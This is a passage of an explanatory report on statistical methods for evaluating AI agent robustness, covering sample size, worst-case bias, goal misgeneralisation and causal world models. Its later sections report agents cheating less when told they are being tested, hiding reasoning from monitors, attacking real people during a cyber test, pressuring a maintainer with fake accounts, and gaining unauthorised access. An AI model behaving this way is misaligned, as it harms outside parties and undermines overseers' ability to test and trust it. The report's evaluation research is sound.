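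The number needed varies a lot between benchmarks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) used finished benchmark results to check how large a random subset of tasks had to be to give the same answer as the full set about which of two systems was better. The subset had to represent each group of tasks, lead to a wrong decision at most 5% of the time and leave at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. On AppWorld, which tests agents that operate everyday apps, 15% of the tasks were enough. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, needed 90%. On the related SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left too many comparisons undecided.

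These results show how well part of a benchmark predicts the rest of it, but not that the full benchmark has enough tasks to support a claim about new tasks.

For measures more complicated than an average, an evaluator can estimate the error with a bootstrap. The evaluator draws *M* environments from the test with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each time an environment is drawn, all of both agents' runs in it are included. The evaluator then recalculates the measure. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an approximate 95% interval.

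Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend a different version, which resamples the runs within each task but keeps every task. The resulting interval reflects only the variation between runs. Mahmud and colleagues also kept their tasks fixed. The largest average drop they found was 6.7 points over 26 tasks, but three tasks account for about two thirds of it, and the average drop on the other 23 was only about 2.5 points. A resample of the tasks might include those three several times or leave them out, which would make the interval wider.

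The paper acknowledges that its results provide little evidence about individual tasks. With 20 runs of each version, only changes of about 25 points or more could be statistically significant. Of 432 comparisons, each for a single task and agent, 14 were significant, fewer than the roughly 22 that chance alone could produce. The averages are more convincing because six of the 16 were significant, when chance would produce about one.

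Resampling by environment also assumes that the environments are independent. The 56 environments in *The Expanded Othello AI Arena* are not, because they share seven layouts and eight winning conditions. For a claim about new layouts, an evaluator should resample whole layouts, each with all its winning conditions, which leaves only seven units to resample.

### Why the observed minimum is too low

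Random error largely cancels out in an average, but it biases the minimum downward, because the lowest score tends to come from an environment where the agent was unlucky. Suppose an agent truly succeeds 80% of the time in each of 50 environments, and an evaluator runs it ten times in each. Its worst observed success rate will be about 49% on average. That would rise to about 59% with only ten environments, or to about 71% with 50 environments and 100 runs in each.

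This bias can also hide real weaknesses. If a second agent is the same except for one environment where it succeeds only 50% of the time, its true minimum is 30 points lower than the first agent's. With 50 environments and ten runs in each, its observed minimum averages about 43%, only 6 points lower than the first agent's.

The simplest remedy is to rerun the agent in its worst environments and use only the new results, as Rutherford and colleagues did with their mazes. For the first agent, the new runs would average 80%. An evaluator should retest several environments, because the lowest-scoring one may not be where the agent is truly weakest.

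A tail average reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The average of the first agent's five lowest scores would be about 57%, still 23 points too low. Tail averages therefore also need fresh runs.

A third remedy is a statistical model that pools information across environments. In a simple version, the estimate for an environment is

overall average + *k* × (observed rate − overall average), with *k* = τ²/(τ² + *w*/*N*).

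If the true rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, then *k* is 0.4 for ten runs, so an observed rate of 50% becomes an estimate of 68%. Noisier runs move the estimate closer to the overall average.

The model can be wrong about an unusual environment because it treats every environment as a typical member of the same group. If an agent cannot function in one environment and fails all ten runs there, the same formula estimates its success rate there at 48%. Evaluators should therefore use such a model to choose which environments to retest, not to dismiss ten straight failures. Including the kind of change in the model would help, because the estimate for each environment could then draw on results from others with the same rule change.

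Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem. A resample can never have a lower minimum than the original data, and about 64% of resamples from 50 environments contain the worst one and so have the same minimum.

### Whether the Othello baselines really differ

In *The Expanded Othello AI Arena*, PPO's lowest win rate against the random opponent was 23.6%, and Adaptive Minimax's was 18.6%. The published percentages suggest that each agent played 20 games on each of the seven layouts per condition. If so, PPO won 33 of 140 games in its worst condition, and Adaptive Minimax won 26 of 140 in its worst condition.

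The difference of 5 points has a standard error of 4.9, which gives a 95% interval from about −4.5 to 14.5 points. Chance alone could easily produce a difference this large. Detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% probability would take about 1,000 games per agent.

Adaptive Minimax won 26 games in one narrow condition and 27 in the other, which is too close to tell which condition is worst for it. With the two narrow conditions combined, PPO leads by 6.1 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 12.9. That is slightly better evidence that PPO wins more often under the hardest conditions, but it still isn't conclusive.

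The difference in means is much clearer. Adaptive Minimax's average over all eight conditions is 8 points higher, with an interval from 4.7 to 11.4. An evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the trained Adaptive Minimax agent wins more often on average against this opponent, but not about which agent has the better worst case.

These intervals apply only to the same agents on the same layouts. Training is partly random for both agents, so retraining them could produce better or worse players, and more games between the existing players can't measure this variation.

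### Two unstable rankings

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) tested 14 learning methods on a puzzle made from a row of cells, each of which changes according to a hidden rule about its neighbours. The agent can intervene in the row but must learn the rule's effects from experience. The study has 195 results per method for rules used in training, but only five tasks for rules withheld from training. The table shows success rates for four of the methods.

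| Method | Familiar rules | Withheld rules | Published 95% interval, withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SGN-MPC | 79.6% | 20.3% | 0.7–39.9% |
| PlaNet-MPC | 79.4% | 13.3% | 1.5–25.1% |
| PEARL-DQN | 54.6% | 30.7% | 1.9–59.5% |
| DQN | 54.4% | 17.3% | 2.7–31.9% |

PEARL-DQN rose from fourth place on familiar rules to first on withheld ones. Pan suggests, plausibly, that it did well because it is designed to infer which task it is facing. But its lead over SGN-MPC is 10 points, with a standard error of about 18 points if the two results are treated as independent, so Pan is right to avoid strong claims about the ranking.

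Even the published intervals are too narrow. Pan multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which is right for large samples, but the usual multiplier for five tasks is 2.78. With that multiplier, PEARL-DQN's interval would run from 0 to 71%. The evidence that SGN-MPC does worse on withheld rules is much stronger, because its success rate fell by 59 points.

Pan recommends at least 10 to 15 independent repetitions with different random seeds, and ideally 20 to 30 when results vary a lot. Pan also plans to add more withheld rules, which is at least as important because 30 repetitions on the same five rules would still test only those five.

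The other study, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), tested five language models on a game in which the agent collects three keys and leaves through a door. The agent sees only the 5×5 area around it, and the observations contain errors. Some tiles have hidden effects, hazards spread, and the agent's movements may become less reliable partway through. Each model played 50 random games on each grid size, and the success rates are below.

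| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro led on the smallest and largest grids, and Gemini 3 Flash led on the middle one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute the changes in ranking to how well each model's strategy suits the conditions, but chance is a simpler explanation for much of the variation. A success rate near 40% from 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and Pro's lead on the smallest grid was a single game. Even Flash's 14-point lead over Pro on the middle grid is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference.

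Over all 150 games, the top three models are within 3 points of one another. Qwen3 is clearly much worse, since it won only one game. If the models all played the same random games, a paired comparison might separate some of the others.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time, with five games for each setting. Some models did better with moderate observation noise than with none, which they interpret as a possible benefit of noise. But if an agent wins half its games, its win rate over five games has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so differences like these would be common even if noise had no effect.

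### What the interquartile mean discards

Ignoring extreme scores can make results more stable. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. They had in mind reinforcement-learning research, where training takes a lot of compute and most studies train an agent three to ten times.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tested five learning methods on 26 Atari games, training each method 100 times, and then checked what smaller samples would have shown. When one set of scores was artificially raised by 25%, detecting the improvement reliably with the median took about 25 runs per game. Detecting a 10% increase took about 100. The interquartile mean required fewer runs than the median and, unlike the ordinary mean, couldn't be dominated by an exceptional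 score in one game.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of the results, which may be the most important quarter in a test of robustness. Adaptive Minimax's eight average win rates against the random opponent have an interquartile mean of 76.6%, compared with 66.6% for PPO. The calculation leaves out both of the narrow conditions, where each agent did worst, so Adaptive Minimax would still get 76.6% if it lost every game in them.

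Pooling individual pass-or-fail runs is even worse. Any agent that succeeds in at least 75% of its runs has an interquartile mean of 100%, because all its failures fall in the bottom quarter, which the calculation drops. This could include an agent that always fails when the rules change.

It is better to average all the runs within each environment and then take a tail average across environments. The interquartile mean can help when one unusually high score distorts an environment's average, but it would still discard occasional failures. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which show the share of runs that score above each threshold. These suit a robustness test much better than the interquartile mean because they keep the low scores visible.

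### Testing for consistency

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, used statistical tests to decide whether an agent was consistent. They reworded tasks or altered the tasks' surroundings without changing what the agent had to achieve, measured how often pairs of runs agreed on success or failure, and tested whether the agreement was lower than 100%. They calculated the error from the variation between tasks, so extra runs of the same task didn't count as new tasks.

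Perfect agreement is an unrealistic standard, and a single disagreement disproves it without any test. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every run, two runs agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), even when the task stays the same. A significant result therefore doesn't show that rewording affected the agent. An interval for the level of agreement would be more informative, as would a test against a tolerable level such as 95%.

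Raj and colleagues' test of the agents' actions is better designed because it checks whether runs of the original task differ from runs of the altered one more than repeated runs of the same version differ from each other. In one altered version, the agent had to fetch a bug report from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the instructions. On a scale where 1 means identical, an agent using Kimi-K2 scored 0.93 for the mix of actions it took but 0.55 for their order, so it mostly used the same tools in a different sequence.

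A different order of actions isn't necessarily a fault, since fetching the report adds a step. For a robustness test, the change in success rate matters more, and the action scores can help explain it.

### Searching for bad environments

A random sample will probably miss rare weaknesses, so some evaluators search for them deliberately. Samvelyan describes MADRID, a method for testing a trained agent that plays simulated football. It starts with random positions of the players and ball, makes small changes to them, and measures regret, which is how much better a reference agent does than the tested agent from the same position. It divides the pitch into 160 areas and keeps the position with the highest regret for each area and reference agent, which prevents the search from returning only variations of one weakness. One of the weaknesses it found in TiZero, a football-playing program, involved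 the offside rule.

Such a search gives an upper bound on the agent's worst-case score. If fresh runs confirm that the agent scores 10% in some environment, its worst case is 10% or lower, and a longer search might find something worse. The fresh runs are essential because a search that tries thousands of environments will find many where the agent scored badly only by chance.

A search for environments where an agent fails can't measure how common those environments are. If the agent fails in 300 of the 1,000 environments tried, the 30% reflects how well the search finds failures. A rare weakness and a widespread one could give the same percentage. A fair comparison also requires a separate search for each agent, with the same budget, because environments aimed at one agent, as AGNI's are, can bias the results.

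To estimate how common failures are, the evaluator has to draw environments at random. Even a perfect result leaves room for doubt. If an agent passes in all of 56 randomly drawn environments, the 95% upper bound on the share where it fails is

1 − 0.05^(1/56) = 5.2%.

If the agent failed in 5.2% of all environments, a random sample of 56 would include none of those failures 5% of the time. Lowering this upper bound from 5.2% to 1% takes 299 environments without a failure.

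This calculation assumes that the evaluator ran the agent enough times in each environment to tell whether it passes reliably. One successful run is not enough, because an agent that fails half the time can still succeed once. The calculation also assumes 56 independent draws, but the environments in the Othello suite were not drawn independently. Even if its seven layouts were a random sample, an agent that passed on all seven could still fail on up to 35% of layouts by the same calculation.

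## What a robustness score does and does not show

A high robustness score shows that the agent did well in the test. People often infer more from it. They may conclude that the agent adapted to the test environments, understands them, or pursues the intended goal, or that it will cope with new environments, behave the same way in ordinary use, and be safe. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence, and adding more environments or runs of the same kind often doesn't provide it.

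### New environments of the same kind

If an evaluator draws environments at random from a large collection, the average score estimates how the agent would do on further draws from that collection, but not on environments from elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues therefore define robustness over a set of conditions that the evaluator declares in advance.

Suppose an agent averages 90 out of 100 in a test with six kinds of change, and 20% of the environments where people use it contain a kind that the test left out. If the agent still averages 90 in the rest, its overall average in use could be as low as

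0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72

or as high as

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 100 = 92.

The test's 95% interval might be 88 to 92, but that accounts only for chance in drawing the environments and running the agent. Testing more environments of the same six kinds would narrow the interval, but the agent's score in actual use could still be 72. If the untested kind makes up only 5% of use, that score must be between 85.5 and 90.5. Finding out how common untested changes are can therefore be more useful than running a larger test.

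An evaluator can roughly estimate how an agent will handle an untested kind of change by leaving out one known kind at a time. If there are six known kinds, the developers prepare the agent for five and the evaluator tests it on the sixth, and they repeat this until each kind has been left out once. If scores average 90 on the prepared kinds and 70 on the omitted ones, 70 is the better guess for a change that nobody thought of. It is only a guess because the same people thought of all six kinds. The drop can also be much larger, as it was for some methods in Pan's hidden-rule puzzles.

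### Adaptation or prior knowledge

An agent can succeed under unusual rules because it worked them out during the test or because it already knew them. The network that Kim, Lee and Hwang trained on randomised Othello boards learned nothing during its games, and a language model may have read about Reverse Othello. The difference matters if people will use the agent under rules that don't appear in anything it learned from, but not if they will only use it on boards like these.

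Two controls help separate adaptation from prior knowledge. One takes away the learning budget, and the other replaces familiar rules with newly made ones. The invented example below uses both.

| Condition | Agent R | Agent S |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar rules, with learning budget | 85 | 80 |
| Familiar rules, no learning budget | 83 | 45 |
| New rules, with learning budget | 40 | 74 |
| New rules, no learning budget | 38 | 42 |

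R gains only 2 points from the budget under either set of rules, so nearly all of its score of 85 comes from prior knowledge. S gains 35 points under familiar rules and 32 under new ones. An evaluator who ran only the first condition would have ranked R higher and might have concluded that it adapts better.

An agent given no budget can sometimes still learn during the scored game. In a full game of Othello, each player makes about 30 moves and sees the effect of each one, so an agent may learn a new capture rule as it plays. The gain from the budget would then understate how much the agent adapted.

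Conversely, an agent may depend on the budget for reasons other than learning about the environment. A program that writes its strategy during a preparation minute has no strategy without that minute, even if it would have written the same one for any board. A fairer control lets the program prepare on the ordinary board and then play on the changed one. If its score hardly falls, it wasn't using the minute to learn about the change.

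Clearing an agent's memory between tasks is a similar control. In ReScopeBench, this lowered Gemini-4-Argon's score by about two thirds, which is strong evidence that the agent relied on experience from earlier tasks.

New rules have to be about as difficult as the old ones, or a lower score may reflect only the extra difficulty. An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing between equivalent rules at random. Suppose a coin toss before each run decides which of two identical keys opens a door, and the agent gets one scored attempt. An agent without any evidence from that run can succeed at most 50% of the time on average, however much it has memorised. If it can try the keys before the scored attempt and succeeds in 90% of many runs, it must have learned which key works.

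Prior knowledge can still help despite the coin toss. The agent may know from training to try both keys. This is knowledge of how to learn, which a test of adaptation should reward.

Zhu and colleagues treat contamination, where a model has already seen test material, as a separate problem from holding the agent and the conditions constant. Even in a well-controlled comparison of two models, one may score higher because it has seen more of the test material.

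### What Richens and Everitt proved

Success under many different changes might suggest that an agent understands how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

Their theorem is about causal models, which consist of a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Unlike a list of correlations, a causal model can predict what will happen when someone intervenes. For example, a thermometer's reading and the temperature of a room rise together, but only a causal model can predict that heating the room will raise the reading, while holding a match to the thermometer will raise the reading without noticeably warming the room.

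Richens and Everitt consider local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. Examples are setting it to a fixed value, moving an object by a fixed distance or turning every "yes" into a "no". A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with set probabilities.

The theorem assumes that an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all decision problems of the type the theorem covers, an observer who knows the agent's goal can then reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers everything that affects the agent's reward, including variables the agent never sees. For small δ, the possible error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and if δ is zero the model is exact. The exceptions are finely tuned problems, such as one where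 a variable affects how much the reward varies but never its average.

The proof works by looking for the point at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose an agent guesses whether a hidden gate is open and gets 1 point if it is right. The gate is normally open with probability *p*, which the observer doesn't know. The observer asks what the agent would guess if someone forced the gate open with probability *q* and otherwise left it alone. The chance that the gate is open is then

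*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*.

An optimal agent guesses "closed" when the probability that the gate is open is below one half and "open" when it is above. If the agent switches at *q* = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5, so *p* = 0.2. The observer has learned how often the gate is open without looking at it. They can also repeat the procedure with a lever held up and then held down. If the switching point moves, the lever affects the gate.

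The estimate of *p* is less precise when the agent has some regret. When the gate is open with probability *x*, choosing the worse guess loses |2*x* − 1| points on average. An agent with regret of up to 0.1 could switch guesses anywhere between *x* = 0.45 and *x* = 0.55, so *p* could be between 0.12 and 0.28. Richens and Everitt note that the observer may miss weak causal links for this reason.

They also proved the converse, that someone with a sufficiently accurate causal model can find decisions with low regret under all these interventions.

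### Why a test average isn't enough

The theorem applies only if the agent's regret stays below a limit under every mixture of interventions on every variable in the environment, and there are infinitely many such mixtures. A benchmark has a finite number of environments, and a low average regret doesn't ensure low regret in each of them. An agent with an average regret of 5 points over 56 environments could have a regret of 100 in two of them.

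A high average doesn't require a causal model either. A large enough lookup table could list a good action for every situation that arises in a finite set of known environments. It would fail in situations it didn't list, but a finite test might not include any.

Most tests of adaptive agents also fall outside the theorem for other reasons. It covers only decisions that affect the reward directly, not through other parts of the environment, such as estimating a patient's risk from their symptoms. Othello doesn't qualify because every move changes the board. The theorem also assumes that the goal stays fixed, which excludes Reverse Othello, and that no variables are added, which excludes larger boards.

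Finally, it concerns agents that know what has changed but can't practise in the changed environment. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions to see what happens, so good decisions require knowing how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms. An agent that isn't told what has changed faces a harder problem, so it needs at least the same knowledge to cope. But an agent with a learning budget can gather new evidence in each environment, so it could arrive with no causal model and still find a good strategy by trial and error.

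Later work has addressed some of these limits. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper on that case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also let actions change the environment. They show that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model. This setting is closer to what game-playing and computer-using agents do, but the result still assumes competence across a whole range of goals, which a finite test can't establish.

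The word "learn" is also open to objection. The theorem shows that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions under many different interventions. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of having learned such a model. That is reasonable if understanding means only that the agent's decisions contain the information needed to reconstruct the model. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent stores a model in a form it could use for another purpose, since the observer does the reconstruction.

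Researchers can get more direct evidence by looking inside an agent. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 study, led by Kenneth Li, of a network that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered it, the network's predictions changed to match, even for boards outside its training. This is good evidence that the network used a model of the board, and a win rate alone couldn't have provided it.

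### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. This can happen even when the reward is correct, because training doesn't distinguish the intended goal from the substitute. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the problem was instead the reward, since the original scoring gave agents points for fighting monkeys.

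*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. It could learn to look for the cheese or to go to the corner.

If the cheese is in the corner of every test maze, a mouse that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner can take the same path every time. Their average scores, minimum scores, tail averages and regrets are then identical. Testing 10,000 of these mazes instead of ten doesn't show which goal a mouse has.

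Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze "non-distinguishing" if every strategy that is best for the substitute goal is also best for the intended one. They built three kinds of environment on 15×15 grids and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the agents on 256 levels designed to separate the goals. The table shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels an agent needed in training to learn the intended goal, when the training levels came at random from a fixed mix.

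| Environment | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On the levels that separated the goals, they scored poorly for the intended goal but highly for the substitute, because they could still navigate but went to the wrong place.

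These thresholds don't hold in general. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention that 2% was enough in an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which used a modified version of the game CoinRun. They also found that much longer training made agents slightly more reliable when the cheese was on a dish.

Ordinary training can fail to correct a behaviour that rarely loses reward. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward on average, so training that stops within 1% of the best possible average could leave this behaviour in place.

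Suppose the mouse always goes to the corner, and the cheese is there in all but ten of 1,000 test mazes. The mouse misses the cheese in those ten and scores 99% on average. Its average over the worst 1% of mazes is zero, so a tail average would reveal the problem. But if the test left out those ten mazes, both averages would be 100% and neither would reveal it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that search for levels where the agent has high regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese isn't where the mouse goes, so these methods select more of those mazes. They proved that an agent whose largest regret is close to the smallest possible can't misgeneralise badly, as long as the levels it later meets are ones the search could have chosen.

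The regret-based methods all worked in the corner maze when 1% of levels separated the goals, while random training needed 10%. The strongest method edited existing levels and used the exact best score for each one. It learned the intended goal in all three environments at every positive share of goal-separating levels tested, down to 0.001%. But when it had to estimate the best score in the keys-and-chests environment, it did worse than random training because agents rarely achieved a high score there by chance.

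An evaluator can borrow from this design by listing the features that have always accompanied the goal, such as its position, its colour or a nearby object, and separating each one from the goal in some of the tests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with 122 mazes that had the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions, which showed where in the maze each agent stopped finding the cheese. Scoring the substitute goal also helps, because a mouse that wanders aimlessly and one that goes straight to the corner may both score zero for cheese but need different remedies.

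These tests can cover only the substitute goals an evaluator thinks of, and somebody has to decide which goal is intended in each new case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also warn that making agents more capable in new environments without correcting their goals could make outcomes worse. An agent with the wrong goal does more damage if changes in its surroundings rarely stop it.

### Tests and ordinary use

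A benchmark can't show whether an agent behaves differently outside tests, because every environment in it is part of a test. Similarly, if the cheese is always in the corner of the maze, you can't tell whether the mouse is looking for the cheese or the corner.

Language models increasingly consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, describes this trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the same figure. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within months.

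In 96% of runs, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. That doesn't mean it concluded each time that it was, or that it behaved differently in those runs. The figure also doesn't show how often the model considers this in ordinary use. If the rate were the same in real jobs, it would do little to distinguish tests from real work.

The blogger cheema distinguishes awareness of a test from "evaluation invariance", the degree to which a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that test awareness had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema notes that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information,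 nobody can correct a test score for the effect.

Two experiments measured the effect on behaviour more directly. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if recognising a test made them behave better. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

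The other experiment, from the blogger peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), used a task that tempts an agent to cheat. When peralice added one sentence telling the agent that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The results come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative. They don't necessarily conflict with the OpenAI result, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

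AISI's finding concerns an alignment evaluation, so it is only indirect evidence about capability scores. A model that tries its best in every environment would get the same capability score whether or not it suspected a test. Suspicion could raise the score if it made the model more careful or led it to look for weaknesses in the grading, or lower it if the model held back. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which language models did worse on tests that seemed to be about safety and better on tests that seemed to be about capability.

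A high capability score is good evidence that the agent can do the task under test conditions, provided it didn't cheat or already know the answers. A low score is weaker evidence that it can't. Neither score shows what the agent will choose to do in ordinary use.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort a comparison between original and changed environments. If an unusual rule makes the changed environment look artificial, the agent may suspect a test more often there. Some of the difference in scores would then come from the suspicion and not from the new rule. An evaluator can check for this by stating the test's purpose in some runs of both versions and omitting it in others.

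Reading the agent's reasoning helps, but the agent may suspect a test without writing that down. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. Records from real use are a better check. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with deliberate attempts to find bad behaviour. Evaluators could check a robustness score in a similar way, by comparing the agent's success after changes that occurred naturally in use with its success after similar changes in the test.

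### How bad the failures are

A success rate measures how often an agent fails, but not the consequences of its failures. Suppose two agents each succeed in 950 of 1,000 runs. The first agent stops and asks for help in all 50 of its failures. The second does so in 45 and deletes a customer's records in the other five. Both have a 95% success rate and could have the same robustness score, but most companies would prefer the first agent.

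Even a successful run can be harmful. In July 2026, AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally accompany Anthropic's general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the challenge in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

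If a challenge is scored only on whether the agent retrieves the data, an agent that gets it by attacking a stranger passes, while one that stops because the only way forward is outside the permitted scope fails. Evaluators therefore need to check what the agent did in successful runs as well as failed ones.

Test awareness makes these cases harder to judge. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the challenge in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the agent's reasoning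 describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because an agent that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can do real harm.

The most serious failures may be too rare to affect an average score. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

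A rate of four in 481 million would be too small to show up in any success rate, but it is also a misleading measure of risk. An agent can't break into an outside system without a connection, and Anthropic's first scan, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts. An evaluator should count serious failures as a share of the runs in which they were possible. Even if no serious failures occur, the number of such runs limits what the evaluator can conclude. Ruling out a true rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 independent runs without a serious failure.

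Evaluators can report severity simply by sorting runs into success within the rules, harmless failure, reversible damage, and irreversible damage. Successful runs that break the rules also belong in the damage categories. The evaluator has to judge what each action would have done outside the test, because deleting a file from a temporary copy of a computer does no real harm. Separate counts for each kind of change are also useful, because an agent might fail as often after a layout change as after a rule change but do damage only after the rule change.

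### What a report should state

Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to say what they are testing and which conditions they hold fixed or vary. Readers of a robustness score need that and some further information:

- the exact model and harness, and what the agent could remember between environments;
- the learning budget, the point at which scoring began, and the results without the budget or with memory cleared;
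- how the evaluator chose the environments, the number and average score for each kind of change, and the results for combined changes;
- what the developers or the model could have seen beforehand;
- the reference for scaling scores, the weights, and a measure of the worst results alongside the average;
- the number of environments and runs, and whether the margin of error applies to new environments or only to those in the test;
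- which substitute goals the environments could distinguish from the intended one;
- any signs that the agent recognised the test, and any comparison with ordinary use;
- the number and nature of serious failures, and how many runs gave the agent an opportunity to cause one.
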